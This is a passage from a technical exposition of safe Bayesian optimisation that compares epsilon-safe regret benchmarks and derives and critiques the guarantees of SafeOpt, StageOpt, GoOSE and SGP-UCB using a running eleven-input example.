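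Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use as their benchmark the best value among all inputs with q(x) ≥ ε, whether or not the search can reach them from its seeds. This benchmark usually lies between f*_ε and f*. In the example at ε = 0.1 it is 5.0, at input 10. They state that it is at least f*_ε for any seed set, which is true if every seed has a slack of at least ε. A seed with less slack belongs to the reachable region but is excluded from the benchmark, so if it has the highest value in the region, f*_ε can exceed the benchmark.

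The linear growth appears in their experiments, which ran several algorithms for 500 trials each on random functions over 100 inputs. A version of GP-UCB that chose only among certified inputs and had no separate exploration phase had almost linear regret, because its certified set never expanded properly. The earlier argument applies here too, since a search confined to any set whose best value is below the benchmark loses at least the difference at every trial, even if the algorithm itself caused the confinement.

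Amani and colleagues found that, when the seed set was large, their new algorithm had lower regret than two algorithms that certify inputs by the Lipschitz condition: a version of SafeOpt, and StageOpt, a 2018 method that expands the certified set before optimising. They explain that the reachable regions of these two did not contain the benchmark input. Measuring regret from f*_ε would have removed the constant loss this caused SafeOpt and StageOpt, and the new algorithm would have had negative regret whenever it tried an input better than f*_ε. The reachable optimum is therefore a fair standard for how well a search uses a given starting point and certification method, but it hides the loss caused by a certification method that is too cautious.

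### Scores below zero

Unlike ordinary regret, which cannot be negative because no input has a value above f*, ε-safe regret can be negative whether the search is safe or unsafe.

In the example with ε = 0.3, the regret over the six trials sums to −1.5, even though every trial was safe. The search reduced its uncertainty about q(4) to less than ε, so it got past the bottleneck at input 4 and evaluated three inputs with values above the benchmark of 2.0.

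There is a limit to how far below zero such a search can go. Inside R̄_0(S_0), the region for perfect knowledge of the constraint, no value exceeds f*_0. So any trial there satisfies

f*_ε − f(x_t) ≥ −(f*_0 − f*_ε).

At ε = 0.3 the limit is −(3.4 − 2.0) = −1.4, and the trial at input 7 reaches it. At ε = 0.1 the two optima are equal, so no trial in the region can score below zero.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a search that relies on Lipschitz inference stays within that region, and the limit applies to every trial of its run. The limit may not hold for a search that certifies inputs by the GP's confidence bounds, as GoOSE did in the experiments of Turchetta and colleagues. In the eleven-point example, a search that certified input 10 this way would score 3.4 − 5.0 = −1.6 at ε = 0.1, below the limit of zero, without any violation.

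An unsafe trial can have even lower regret. Input 9 violates the constraint but has the highest value in the domain, so its ε-safe regret at ε = 0.1 is 3.4 − 5.5 = −2.1. A search that tried input 2 once and then input 9 five times would have a cumulative ε-safe regret of −8.1, compared with 6.9 for the search that took only safe steps.

In Sui and colleagues' 2015 experiments, GP-UCB, which ignores the constraint, had negative regret. Bottero and colleagues found the same for an unconstrained search. Bottero and colleagues describe simple regret as the distance to the best safe input tried so far, but their formula uses the best of all trials, safe or not. With that formula, a single trial at input 9 fixes the simple regret at −2.1 for the rest of the run. Restricting the formula to safe trials would solve this problem, although a lucky trial at input 10 would still score −1.6.

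Negative scores also make averages over many runs harder to interpret. If one run ends with a simple regret of 2.1 and another with −2.1, their average is zero, the same as for two runs that both found the reachable optimum. An averaged curve that settles at zero is good evidence of success only if no individual run can go below zero.

### Scores at different ε are not comparable

The same six trials have a cumulative ε-safe regret of 6.9 at ε = 0.1 and −1.5 at ε = 0.3. The difference is the number of trials, 6, times the drop in the benchmark, 1.4. At ε = 1.1 the region shrinks to the seed alone, the benchmark falls to 1.0 and the total becomes −7.5. Raising ε can therefore improve a score without changing the search. Raising L can do the same. For example, the total is again −1.5 with L = 1.2 and ε = 0.1.

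The same value of ε may not mean the same thing in two papers. Turchetta and colleagues use ε for the full distance between the upper and lower confidence bounds, whereas Bottero and colleagues use it for the distance from the mean to either bound. An ε of 0.1 in the second paper therefore corresponds to 0.2 in the first.

The seed set causes a similar difficulty, which matters most for methods designed to improve it. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes an antenna-tuning method that chooses its seeds from experience with other antenna problems. Like the earlier work, it takes the best input reachable from the seeds at accuracy ε as its benchmark, but better seeds can raise that benchmark. In the eleven-point example at ε = 0.1, adding input 10 to the seed set raises the benchmark from 3.4 to 5.0, and the cumulative regret of the same six trials from 6.9 to 16.5. Anyone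 measuring the benefit of better seeds should score the searches from both seed sets against a common benchmark, or compare the values they find.

### Why violations need a separate count

The formula for ε-safe regret includes the value of the objective at the input tried, but not the value of the constraint there. The constraint affects only the benchmark, so two inputs with the same value of f get the same score even if one is safe and the other would crash the drone. Ordinary regret has the same limitation.

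A fair comparison therefore also needs the number of trials with q(x_t) < 0. In the example, the careful search has a regret of 6.9 and no violations, while the reckless one has a lower regret of −8.1 but five violations. Adding a penalty for each violation to the regret would give a single score, but would require deciding how much objective value a violation is worth. Safe optimisation avoids that decision by treating the constraint as a strict requirement.

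Safety violations also need to be counted for algorithms with a proof of safety, because the proof depends on the model being right. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that safety depends heavily on the GP's hyperparameters, such as the lengthscale, and cites work from 2019 that reported violations when these were wrong.

For the same reason, the count should use the true constraint rather than the algorithm's own predictions. In their fuselage experiments, Liu and colleagues check each setting against a separate model of when the material fails, rather than the GP that chose the setting. One method they compared found good individual settings but tried many unsafe ones, so they conclude that such a method is unsuitable for this kind of manufacturing.

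The two ways of counting can give very different totals. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reports both totals from tests on film ratings and chemical reactions, using a method that falls back on a standard treatment when a new one looks too risky. Only a few of the potential violations the algorithm flagged were real, so its own count was too high. With a badly chosen lengthscale, the count could instead be too low. The paper also reports the largest value found at a safe input, which an unsafe trial cannot improve.

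A reckless search can still finish a single run with no violations. For example, a search that jumps from input 2 to input 10, with no evidence that 10 is safe, has no violations and a simple regret of −1.6 at ε = 0.1. A jump one step shorter would have landed on input 9, which is unsafe. Repeating the comparison over many functions and seed sets, as Sui and colleagues did in 2015, makes such luck easier to detect, because a search that jumps without evidence is likely to hit unsafe inputs in some runs.

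## Guarantees that the final answer is close to the reachable optimum

In 2015, Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their algorithm SafeOpt tries only safe inputs and, after a limited number of trials, can recommend an input whose value is within ε of the reachable optimum. Such a proof is useful because good results in past experiments do not guarantee a good result for the next patient or drone.

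### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

The version below follows Berkenkamp and colleagues, who give the objective and the constraint separate confidence bounds. The bounds on the objective are l_t^f and u_t^f, and those on the constraint are l_t^q and u_t^q. At each input, SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has computed so far. The bounds therefore never widen, and a certified input stays certified.

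Each round starts by updating the certified safe set:

S_t = {x in D : some z in S_{t−1} has l_t^q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0}.

SafeOpt then finds the possible maximisers, the certified inputs that could still be the best:

M_t = {x in S_t : u_t^f(x) ≥ the highest value of l_t^f in S_t}.

It also finds the possible expanders. These are the certified inputs that would certify something new if the constraint there were as high as its upper bound:

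G_t = {z in S_t : some x outside S_t has u_t^q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0}.

The width w_t(x) is the distance between the upper and lower bounds at x for whichever of the two functions is more uncertain there. SafeOpt tries the input with the largest width among the possible maximisers and expanders.

Trying the most uncertain input is an efficient way to learn a function. Srinivas and colleagues showed that, on a fixed set of inputs, this rule yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum information possible from the same number of trials. SafeOpt applies the rule only to certified inputs that could be the best or could expand the certified set, so that it doesn't waste trials on the rest.

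### Why GP-UCB can stall inside the safe set

Take the eleven-point example again, but lower the objective at input 4 from 2.0 to 0.3. The reachable region does not change, and at ε = 0.1 the reachable optimum is still 3.4, at input 7. Suppose the search has certified inputs 0 to 4 and has these bounds:

| x | Bounds on q | Bounds on f | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
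| 0 | 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | no | no |
| 2 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | no | no |
| 3 | 1.45 to 1.75 | 1.35 to 1.65 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.0 to 0.6 | no | yes |

Certifying input 5 from input 4 requires a lower bound of at least 1 on q(4). The current lower bound is 0.9, but the upper bound is 1.5, so more measurements might raise the lower bound enough. SafeOpt chooses between inputs 3 and 4, whose intervals have widths 0.3 and 0.6, and measures input 4 because its interval is wider. Input 0 is as uncertain as input 4, but measuring it would not help.

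GP-UCB restricted to the certified set chooses the input with the highest upper bound on the objective. It tries input 3, where the upper bound is 1.65, rather than input 4, where it is 0.6. More trials at input 3 cannot bring its upper bound below the true value of 1.5, so with a constant confidence multiplier GP-UCB never returns to input 4. Its ε-safe regret is then 3.4 − 1.5 = 1.9 in every later trial.

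A multiplier that grows over time raises the upper bound at input 4, but very slowly. The bounds in the table are for one measurement at input 4, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a multiplier of 3. The multiplier would have to reach about 12 before GP-UCB tried input 4 again. With the schedule that Srinivas and colleagues use for finite domains and δ = 0.1, that takes more than 10^14 trials if measurements at other inputs give no information about input 4. SafeOpt needs two more trials at input 4 to certify input 5, provided the measurements average close to the true value of 1.2.

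The problem is inherent in the original 2015 setting, where one function measures both performance and safety. An input that barely meets the safety threshold therefore has one of the lowest values of any safe input, so GP-UCB gives it low priority even when measuring it would show that more inputs are safe.

### The theorem

At any time, SafeOpt can recommend the certified input with the highest lower bound on the objective:

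x̂_t = argmax over S_t of l_t^f(x).

Suppose that the seeds are safe, the constraint obeys the Lipschitz limit, the functions have norms of at most B, and the confidence multiplier β_t is large enough for the bounds to hold. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following are true:

- q(x_t) ≥ 0 in every round t;
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε in every round t ≥ t*.

Here t* is the smallest whole number for which

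t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{t*}) ≥ C (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + s⁻²),

where |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of inputs in the region for ε = 0. (Both papers write the multiplier as √β_t, so their condition contains β where this one has β².) Each trial measures the objective and every constraint, so Berkenkamp and colleagues replace γ_{t*} with the information gain from that larger number of measurements.

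SafeOpt does not use ε to choose its trials, so the theorem covers every ε. If the search continues, it satisfies the condition for smaller and smaller values of ε, and the guarantee improves.

### Why the theorem holds

Safety follows by induction. If z is safe and SafeOpt uses it to certify x, then q(x) ≥ q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ l_t^q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0, so x is safe too.

For the second part, consider a stretch of rounds in which the certified set does not grow. Upper bounds can only fall and lower bounds can only rise, so inputs can leave M_t and G_t but none can join. The width of the input SafeOpt tries therefore never increases during the stretch. As in the analysis of GP-UCB, the squared widths of all inputs tried add up to at most C β_t² γ_t. After n rounds without growth, the latest width is the smallest of the n, so

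w_t(x_t) ≤ √(C β_t² γ_t / n).

Once n reaches C β_t² γ_t / ε², every possible maximiser and expander has a width of at most ε.

At that point, either the set grows or it already contains all of R̄_ε(S_0). If some input in the region is missing, then there are a certified z and an uncertified x with q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0. The upper bound at z is at least q(z), so z is a possible expander and its width is at most ε. Its lower bound is therefore at least q(z) − ε, which certifies x.

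The certified set always stays inside R̄_0(S_0), so it can grow at most once for each input in that region. Multiplying the length of one stretch by one more than the number of inputs in the region gives the condition for t*.

Finally, let x* be the best certified input once the set contains R̄_ε(S_0). It is a possible maximiser, so its width is at most ε, and

l_t^f(x̂_t) ≥ l_t^f(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε ≥ f*_ε − ε.

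This proves slightly more than the theorem requires, because even the lower bound at the recommended input is within ε of the reachable optimum. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* states its own guarantee in this stronger form, which is useful because the user knows the lower bound but not the true value.

By this argument, the stopping rule in the 2015 paper also has a small problem. It ends the search as soon as all the widths are at most ε, but a newly certified input may already have narrow bounds from nearby measurements, and may be able to certify further inputs that SafeOpt has not yet added. The search should therefore repeat the certification step until it adds no more inputs, and only then check the widths.

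### How many trials the theorem asks for

Nine inputs are reachable in the eleven-point example. With s = 0.1, C is 8 / log(101), or about 1.73. At ε = 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is 1.73 × 10 / 0.01, or about 1,733. Halving ε quadruples it to about 6,934.

The number of trials is much larger, because t* has to be 1,733 times β²γ. The information gain γ is at least what repeating a single input t times would give, which is ½ log(1 + 100t) if the kernel has variance 1. Even with β fixed at 2, as Berkenkamp and colleagues set it for their drone, t* is at least about 54,000 for any such kernel.

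SafeOpt would finish far sooner. After 16 measurements at one input, the standard deviation there is at most 0.1/√16 = 0.025, so with a multiplier of 2 the width is at most 0.1. SafeOpt does not try that input again while any candidate has a width above 0.1. As long as the bounds hold, only nine inputs can be candidates, so all their widths are at most 0.1 after at most 9 × 16 = 144 trials.

The theorem's bound is so loose partly because the proof starts a new count each time the certified set grows, without using the information from earlier trials. The bound also depends on the grid. Moving from a 50 × 50 grid to a 100 × 100 grid roughly quadruples the number of reachable inputs, and therefore the right-hand side of the condition, even though the underlying functions are the same. The theorem is more useful as a proof that the search will succeed than as a way to plan the number of trials.

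The choice of multiplier matters even more. The 2015 paper sets β_t² to 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ). With B = 1, γ_t = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier β_t is about 994. With the same values and s = 0.1, the later formula of Berkenkamp and colleagues gives about 2.5. The two versions of the theorem look almost identical, but their requirements differ greatly because the condition contains the square of the multiplier.

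On a finite domain, γ_t eventually grows only logarithmically, so some finite t* always satisfies the condition. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* obtains its confidence bounds differently. A finite t* is less certain in that setting because it requires the confidence parameter to grow no faster than √t, which the paper does not prove.

Both parts of the theorem also depend on a correct value of B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* describes Real-β-SafeOpt, a variant that takes its multiplier from the theory instead of fixing it by hand. This variant keeps the guarantees only if B is correct, and the paper concludes that no SafeOpt-type method relying on such a norm bound can currently ensure safety in practice.

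*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) drops some of the other assumptions. It proves convergence to within ε of the best value in the largest safely reachable set, including on continuous domains. The theorem shows that a sufficient number of trials exists if the uncertainty that safe measurements can remove shrinks to zero, but it gives no formula for that number. The paper's algorithms choose the safe trials that reveal most about inputs that might be optimal, including inputs not yet certified as safe. SafeOpt, by contrast, expands the safe set in every direction. In the example, it may measure input 1 just to certify input 0, even if input 0 is already known to have a low value.

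### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the ε-safe regret of the recommended input, not of each input tried. In the modified example, a trial at input 4 has an ε-safe regret of 3.4 − 0.3 = 3.1, and the theorem allows any number of such trials before t*. Bounding the total regret over all trials requires a different argument.

The recommended input may also differ from the best input tried. Suppose the search has tried input 7 once, with bounds of 2.9 to 3.9, and input 6 many times, with bounds of 2.95 to 3.05. SafeOpt recommends input 6 because its lower bound is higher. Input 7, the best input tried, has a simple regret of zero, but input 6 has a regret of 0.4. *Transductive Active Learning* defines simple regret as the regret of the recommended input, which is more useful to an engineer who has to choose one setting at the end.

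The theorem uses the same ε to determine the reachable region and to set how far the recommendation may fall short of the best value there. In the original eleven-point example, the guaranteed value is 3.4 − 0.1 = 3.3 at ε = 0.1 but only 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 at ε = 0.3. The smaller region accounts for 1.4 of this 1.6 drop, and the looser tolerance for 0.2. An engineer who would accept a value 0.3 below the best therefore has to set ε = 0.3, which also removes inputs 5 to 8 from the reachable region.

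A shared ε is especially awkward when the objective and the constraint have different units. If one is a force in newtons and the other a temperature in degrees, the function with the larger values will usually have the larger widths and determine most of the trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or dividing each uncertainty by the prior variance of its function.

### StageOpt: one accuracy for each task

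In 2018, Sui and colleagues separated the two tasks. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the certified set by repeatedly trying the possible expander whose constraint is most uncertain. It then runs GP-UCB inside the certified set. GP-UCB is much less likely to stall in this second stage, because the first has already measured the unattractive inputs at the edge. In a clinical trial, the doctors could ask only about comfort in the first stage and start measuring the treatment's benefit in the second.

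The first theorem uses ε for the expansion. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and the certified set contains the reachable region for ε once

t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{nt*}) ≥ C (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε²,

where n is the number of constraints. The proof is the SafeOpt argument without the possible maximisers.

The second theorem uses a separate accuracy ζ for the optimisation. If the second stage runs for Y trials, with Y large enough that

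4√2 · β_Y √(γ_Y / Y) ≤ ζ,

then with probability at least 1 − δ at least one of those trials has a value within ζ of the best in the region. Each theorem may fail with probability δ, so the two together hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.3, StageOpt guarantees a value of 3.4 − 0.3 = 3.1 in the original example, compared with 1.7 for SafeOpt at ε = 0.3. The engineer can loosen the tolerance ζ without shrinking the reachable region.

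The first theorem has a gap when there are several constraints. In the 2018 paper, an expander must be able to certify a new input for all constraints by itself, but the certified set allows different inputs to certify it for different constraints. Suppose one input has plenty of room on the first constraint, another has plenty on the second, and only the two together could certify a third input. Neither counts as an expander, so the first stage may end without measuring them precisely enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by counting an input as an expander if it could help certify a new input for at least one constraint.

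The first stage may also end too soon because of a practical stopping rule. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues stopped expanding when the certified set had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at most. In the example, getting past input 4 can take up to 16 measurements at that input if the noise standard deviation is 0.2 and the multiplier is 2. A ten-round rule could therefore leave the search with only inputs 0 to 4, and the second theorem would then guarantee only a value close to the best among those inputs.

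### The simple-regret bound for the second stage

We can derive a bound like that of the second theorem in a few lines. Suppose the best input in the reachable region is already certified when the second stage begins. The earlier argument for GP-UCB then applies with f*_ε in place of f*:

f*_ε − f(x_t) ≤ 2 β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t).

The smallest of T gaps cannot exceed the root mean square of these limits. Since β_t never decreases, the simple regret after T trials is at most

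2 β_T √((1/T) Σ σ_{t−1}²(x_t)).

If the kernel's variance is at most 1, the sum of the σ² terms is at most 2γ_T / log(1 + s⁻²). This gives

simple regret ≤ 2 β_T √(2γ_T / (T log(1 + s⁻²))).

The certified set may keep growing during the second stage. The argument still holds because it only requires the best input in the original region to remain available.

This bound falls to ζ once T / (β_T² γ_T) reaches C / ζ², which is about 173 for s = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1. Expansion to the same accuracy requires 1,733, ten times as much, because its threshold grows with the number of reachable inputs. On a fine grid, the guarantee for expansion therefore requires a much larger T than the guarantee for optimisation.

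*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the bound as 2β_T √(2γ_T / T), with the noise term log(1 + s⁻²) absorbed into γ_T. For the same β and γ, this is half the bound in the StageOpt theorem. If γ_T keeps its usual definition, leaving out the noise term makes the bound about twice as large as necessary at s = 0.1, but too small once s exceeds about 0.76.

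The regret bound is stated for the input with the best observed value, but with noisy measurements, an unusually high reading can make a mediocre input look best. Recommending the input with the highest lower confidence bound fixes this. In the round with the narrowest confidence interval, the lower confidence bound at the input tried is at least f*_ε minus the interval's width. The recommended input's lower confidence bound is at least as high, so it satisfies the same regret bound.

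### What the additive method changes

Wang and colleagues keep the two stages of StageOpt but adapt them to controllers with many settings. Their main test is an electric motor with six controller gains, which affect one another and so need tuning together. With an ordinary squared exponential kernel, which treats all six as one joint interaction, the model learns slowly from few trials. Their kernel is instead a sum of simpler ones, each covering one gain or a small group of gains.

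If no group has more than two gains, the information gain grows roughly as the number of groups times (log T)³, instead of as (log T)⁷. The second-stage bound then falls faster as T increases, provided the true functions split up in this way. The motor experiment, however, included interactions of every order up to six, which removes most of this theoretical advantage.

Wang and colleagues also replace the search for possible expanders, which is slow because it checks every certified input against every uncertified one. Their method instead tries the most uncertain input near the boundary of the certified set. This cut the computing time per trial in the motor experiment from about 48 to 28 seconds. The two rules are equivalent if uncertainty never decreases along a line from a measured input out to the boundary. This condition holds around a single noise-free measurement with a standard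 kernel but can fail with several measurements. When it fails, they describe their rule as a heuristic.

The guarantee for the first stage also changes. It now assumes that the trials cover the reachable region so densely that every input lies close to one of them, rather than counting expansions. It does not prove that trials near the boundary will achieve this coverage. The number of trials in the theorem also grows exponentially with the number of gains. For example, with six gains, each with a range of one lengthscale, a kernel amplitude of 1, no noise, a multiplier of 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 98 divisions of each range. That makes 98⁶ trials, or almost 900 billion, compared with 100 in each run on the real motor.

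## Guarantees on the regret added up over all trials

The guarantees for SafeOpt and StageOpt concern a single input, either the recommended one or the best one tried. A search can end with an excellent recommendation after hundreds of poor trials, and in a medical application the patient has to undergo all of them.

### The cost of expansion trials

SafeOpt tries the most uncertain input among its possible maximisers and possible expanders, and the two kinds of trial differ in how much regret they can add.

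Suppose the certified set already contains the reachable optimum, and SafeOpt tries a possible maximiser x_t. Let x° be the best certified input. Its value is at most its lower bound plus its width. That lower bound is no higher than the upper bound at x_t, since otherwise x_t would not be a possible maximiser, and the upper bound at x_t exceeds f(x_t) by at most the width there. Because x_t has the largest width of all candidates,

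f*_ε − f(x_t) ≤ f(x°) − f(x_t) ≤ 2 w_t(x_t).

The gap shrinks with the width, so the sum over such trials grows slowly, as it does for GP-UCB.

Nothing similar holds for possible expanders, which SafeOpt selects by their constraint bounds alone. Suppose q(4) is lowered from 1.2 to 0.999 in the modified example, where f(4) is 0.3. Certifying input 5 from input 4 requires q(4) to be at least 1, so the reachable region now ends at input 4 and the reachable optimum is 1.5, at input 3. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a multiplier of 3, the upper bound on q(4) falls below 1 only after about 90,000 measurements at input 4. Until then SafeOpt alternates between inputs 3 and 4, and each trial at input 4 adds 1.2 to the regret. Its cumulative regret would reach about 108,000, even though it would recommend the right input almost from the start.

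Amani and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's regret to its rule of trying the most uncertain input. They consider a linear objective and a known safe set that contains the unit vectors. A measurement at one unit vector gives no information about the others, so the rule keeps trying each in turn forever. With two such inputs, whose values are 1 and 0, cumulative regret after T trials is T/2. But this example leaves out SafeOpt's test for possible maximisers, which would drop the worse input once its upper bound fell below the better one's lower bound. The example is therefore stronger evidence against uncertainty sampling alone than against SafeOpt, whose serious losses come from expansion. Amani and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on 20 linear problems, where it had higher regret than their own algorithm, though they add that its designers did not intend it to minimise regret.

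One remedy is to stop exploring at t* and repeat the recommended input from then on, as SafeOpt did in the paper's main comparison. But the theorem only guarantees that this input's value is within ε of the reachable optimum, so total regret can still grow by up to ε per trial.

### GoOSE: expanding only towards proposed inputs

Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE to avoid expansion that the optimiser does not need. Besides the certified set S_t, it maintains an optimistic set O_t, which contains the inputs that might still turn out to be certifiable. To build O_t, GoOSE starts from the certified inputs and repeatedly applies the operator

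o_t(S) = {x in D : some z in S has u_t^q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0}

until the set stops changing. This is the reachability operator with the upper confidence bound in place of the true constraint. (When one trial limits the next, the reach and return requirements apply as well.) The search then proceeds as follows.

1. An ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB proposes an input from O_t.
2. If the input is certified, GoOSE measures the objective there and gives the result to the optimiser.
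3. If it is not, GoOSE measures the constraint at a certified input that bears on the proposal, updates both sets, and repeats this until the proposal is either certified or outside O_t.
4. In the latter case the optimiser proposes another input, without having learned anything new about the objective.

In step 3, GoOSE measures only certified inputs whose constraint interval is wider than ε. It ranks the uncertified inputs in O_t by a priority, such as how short the path from each to the proposal is. It then picks the highest-ranked one that some certified input could certify directly if the constraint at that certified input were as high as its upper bound. Of the certified inputs that could do this, it measures the most uncertain. If every uncertified input has the same priority, the rule becomes the 2016 method by the same three authors, which explores the whole boundary.

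Suppose that GP-UCB proposes input 7 in the original eleven-point example, with ε = 0.1. GoOSE can certify it by testing inputs 2 to 6, without testing input 0. If GP-UCB proposes input 10 instead, GoOSE expands towards it as far as input 8. Once GoOSE has estimated the constraint there precisely enough, even the optimistic expansion does not reach input 9, and O_t no longer contains input 10. GoOSE has then used trials on these tests without measuring the proposed input.

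The margin ε in the optimistic set equals the interval width at which GoOSE stops testing a point. If z does not yet certify x but optimistically still could, then u(z) − ε ≥ L·d(z, x) > l(z), so the interval at z is wider than ε and GoOSE may test z again. Once the width reaches ε, the step from z to x is either certified or ruled out. When q(4) is 0.999 and ε is 0.1, about nine measurements rule out the step from 4 to 5, whereas SafeOpt needs 90,000.

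Which of the two happens can depend on the noise. In the original example with ε = 0.3, GoOSE certifies the step from 4 to 5 if the lower bound at 4 reaches 1 before the upper bound falls below 1.3. If the measurements average near the true value of 1.2, GoOSE certifies the step and gets past the bottleneck, even though R̄_ε(S_0) ends there. If they average below 1.15, GoOSE rules the step out.

### The theorem and its corollary

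Under assumptions like those for SafeOpt, the theorem for GoOSE has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every input it visits is safe, and after some number t ≤ t* of constraint tests,

R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ O_t ⊆ S_t ⊆ R̄_0(S_0).

Here t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{t*}) ≥ C |R̄_0(S_0)| / ε².

The middle inclusion means every input the optimiser may propose is already certified, so no further tests are needed. GoOSE uses all t* tests only if the proposals require them.

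The proof counts the tests at each input over the whole run. After n tests at x, the width at x is at most √(C β_t² γ_t / n). Once n reaches C β_t² γ_t / ε², the width is at most ε and GoOSE never tests x again. Multiplying this number of tests by the number of inputs GoOSE could ever certify gives t*. This argument doesn't depend on the order of the tests, so the theorem holds for any priority rule.

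Unlike SafeOpt's proof, this one does not start a new count whenever the certified set grows, but the improvement is tiny. The factor |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 becomes |R̄_0(S_0)|. In the eleven-point example with s = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this lowers the right-hand side from about 1,733 to 1,560, and with a multiplier of 2, t* is still at least 48,000. Most of the looseness comes from bounding the width at each input by the information gained in the entire run. The direct count for SafeOpt, sixteen measurements at each of nine inputs, also applies to GoOSE's tests.

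Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, make the same criticism of SafeOpt's bound. They describe a nearly trivial method with a better guarantee. It measures every certified input until averaging estimates its value to within ε/2, expands the certified set using the Lipschitz constant, and repeats with the new inputs. They also object to the bound's factor for the number of inputs, because an accurate measurement certifies a whole neighbourhood, so dividing the domain more finely should not make the search harder.

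Corollary 1 compares GoOSE with an optimiser that knew the safe region in advance. If the observations so far fully determine the optimiser's next proposal, then there is a set S, with R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ S ⊆ R̄_0(S_0), such that GoOSE measures the objective at exactly the inputs the optimiser would have chosen from S. Turchetta and colleagues conclude that, apart from at most t* constraint tests, GoOSE keeps the optimiser's properties, such as no-regret.

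This is plausible for GP-UCB but not for every optimiser. The early proposals come from an optimistic set that may be much larger than S. GP-UCB picks the input with the highest upper bound, and that input also has the highest upper bound in any subset that contains it. An optimiser that always picked the middle of the set it received would choose differently from the two sets, even though it is deterministic.

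### Cumulative ε-safe regret with GP-UCB as the optimiser

Turchetta and colleagues do not state a regret bound for this combination, but deriving one takes only a few lines. Suppose the confidence bounds on both functions hold. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2δ if each set of bounds fails with probability at most δ.

The argument relies mainly on a lemma in the paper's appendix that O_t contains R̄_ε(S_0) in every round, not only at the end. The upper bound on the constraint is never below its true value, so the optimistic operator includes every step that the reachability operator takes. The exception is a seed with q below ε, which belongs to the reachable region by definition but can drop out of O_t, because the optimistic operator does not automatically keep the inputs it starts from. The argument therefore needs a slack of at least ε at the seeds, whereas the theorem assumes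 only that they are safe.

With that proviso, the reachable optimum is always among the inputs that GP-UCB may propose, so the usual GP-UCB argument applies with f*_ε in place of f*. The ε-safe regret of the i-th objective trial, at input x_i, is at most 2 β_i σ_{i−1}(x_i). Any constraint tests between the proposal and the trial leave this unchanged, since they provide no data on the objective. Adding up N objective trials as in the analysis of GP-UCB gives

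sum over i ≤ N of [f*_ε − f(x_i)] ≤ √(C N β_N² γ_N).

This bound holds from the first objective trial, however small the certified set is at that point.

If constraint tests count as trials, their gaps come on top. Let Δ be the largest gap between f*_ε and any value in R̄_0(S_0). For T trials of both kinds together,

cumulative ε-safe regret ≤ Δ·t* + √(C T β_T² γ_T).

The first term does not grow with T, so the average regret tends to zero under either way of counting, provided β_T² γ_T grows more slowly than T.

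In the eleven-point example at ε = 0.1, Δ is 3.2, the gap at input 0. With t* = 48,000, the first term is about 154,000, which is too large to be useful for a run of a few hundred trials. Counting the tests directly gives a much smaller bound. The gaps at inputs 0 to 8 add up to 13.3, so sixteen tests at each input add at most 213 to the total regret, or about 0.02 to the average over 10,000 trials.

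Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of tests and may not raise the benchmark, so an engineer planning a short run may prefer a larger ε.

### SGP-UCB: learning the constraint from the seeds

Amani and colleagues count every trial from the start. They measure the regret of their algorithm, SGP-UCB (safe GP-UCB), against their more demanding benchmark, the best value among all inputs with q(x) ≥ ε. In the eleven-point example, this benchmark is 5.0, while the reachable optimum is 3.4. If the seeds have a slack of at least ε, an upper bound on this regret also holds for cumulative ε-safe regret.

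SGP-UCB has two phases. For T′ rounds it tries inputs drawn at random from the seed set. It then runs GP-UCB on the inputs whose lower GP bound on the constraint is at or above the threshold, without using a Lipschitz constant. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, and for T large enough, the regret against its benchmark satisfies

R_T ≤ B_f T′ + √(C T β_T² γ_T).

B_f is a bound on how much the objective can vary over the domain, so the first term allows for the worst possible loss in every random trial. For 11 inputs, prior variance 1 and δ = 0.1, the paper's general formula gives a B_f of about 50, although such functions typically vary by only a few units. Amani and colleagues describe the constants in this field as too loose for comparing algorithms.

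The second term is the usual GP-UCB bound, which requires the benchmark input x* to be in the certified set throughout the second phase. Since q(x*) is at least ε, its lower confidence bound is at least ε − 2β_t σ_{t−1}^q(x*), so x* is certified if 2β_t σ_{t−1}^q(x*) ≤ ε. The random trials among the seeds therefore have to leave little uncertainty about the constraint's value at x*, even though x* may be far from all of them.

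This can work if the constraint has only a few unknown coefficients. A straight line has two, for example, so two seeds determine it everywhere, including on the far side of an unsafe input. The required T′ is the larger of

8 s² β_T² / (λ ε²) and (8/λ) log(d_q/δ),

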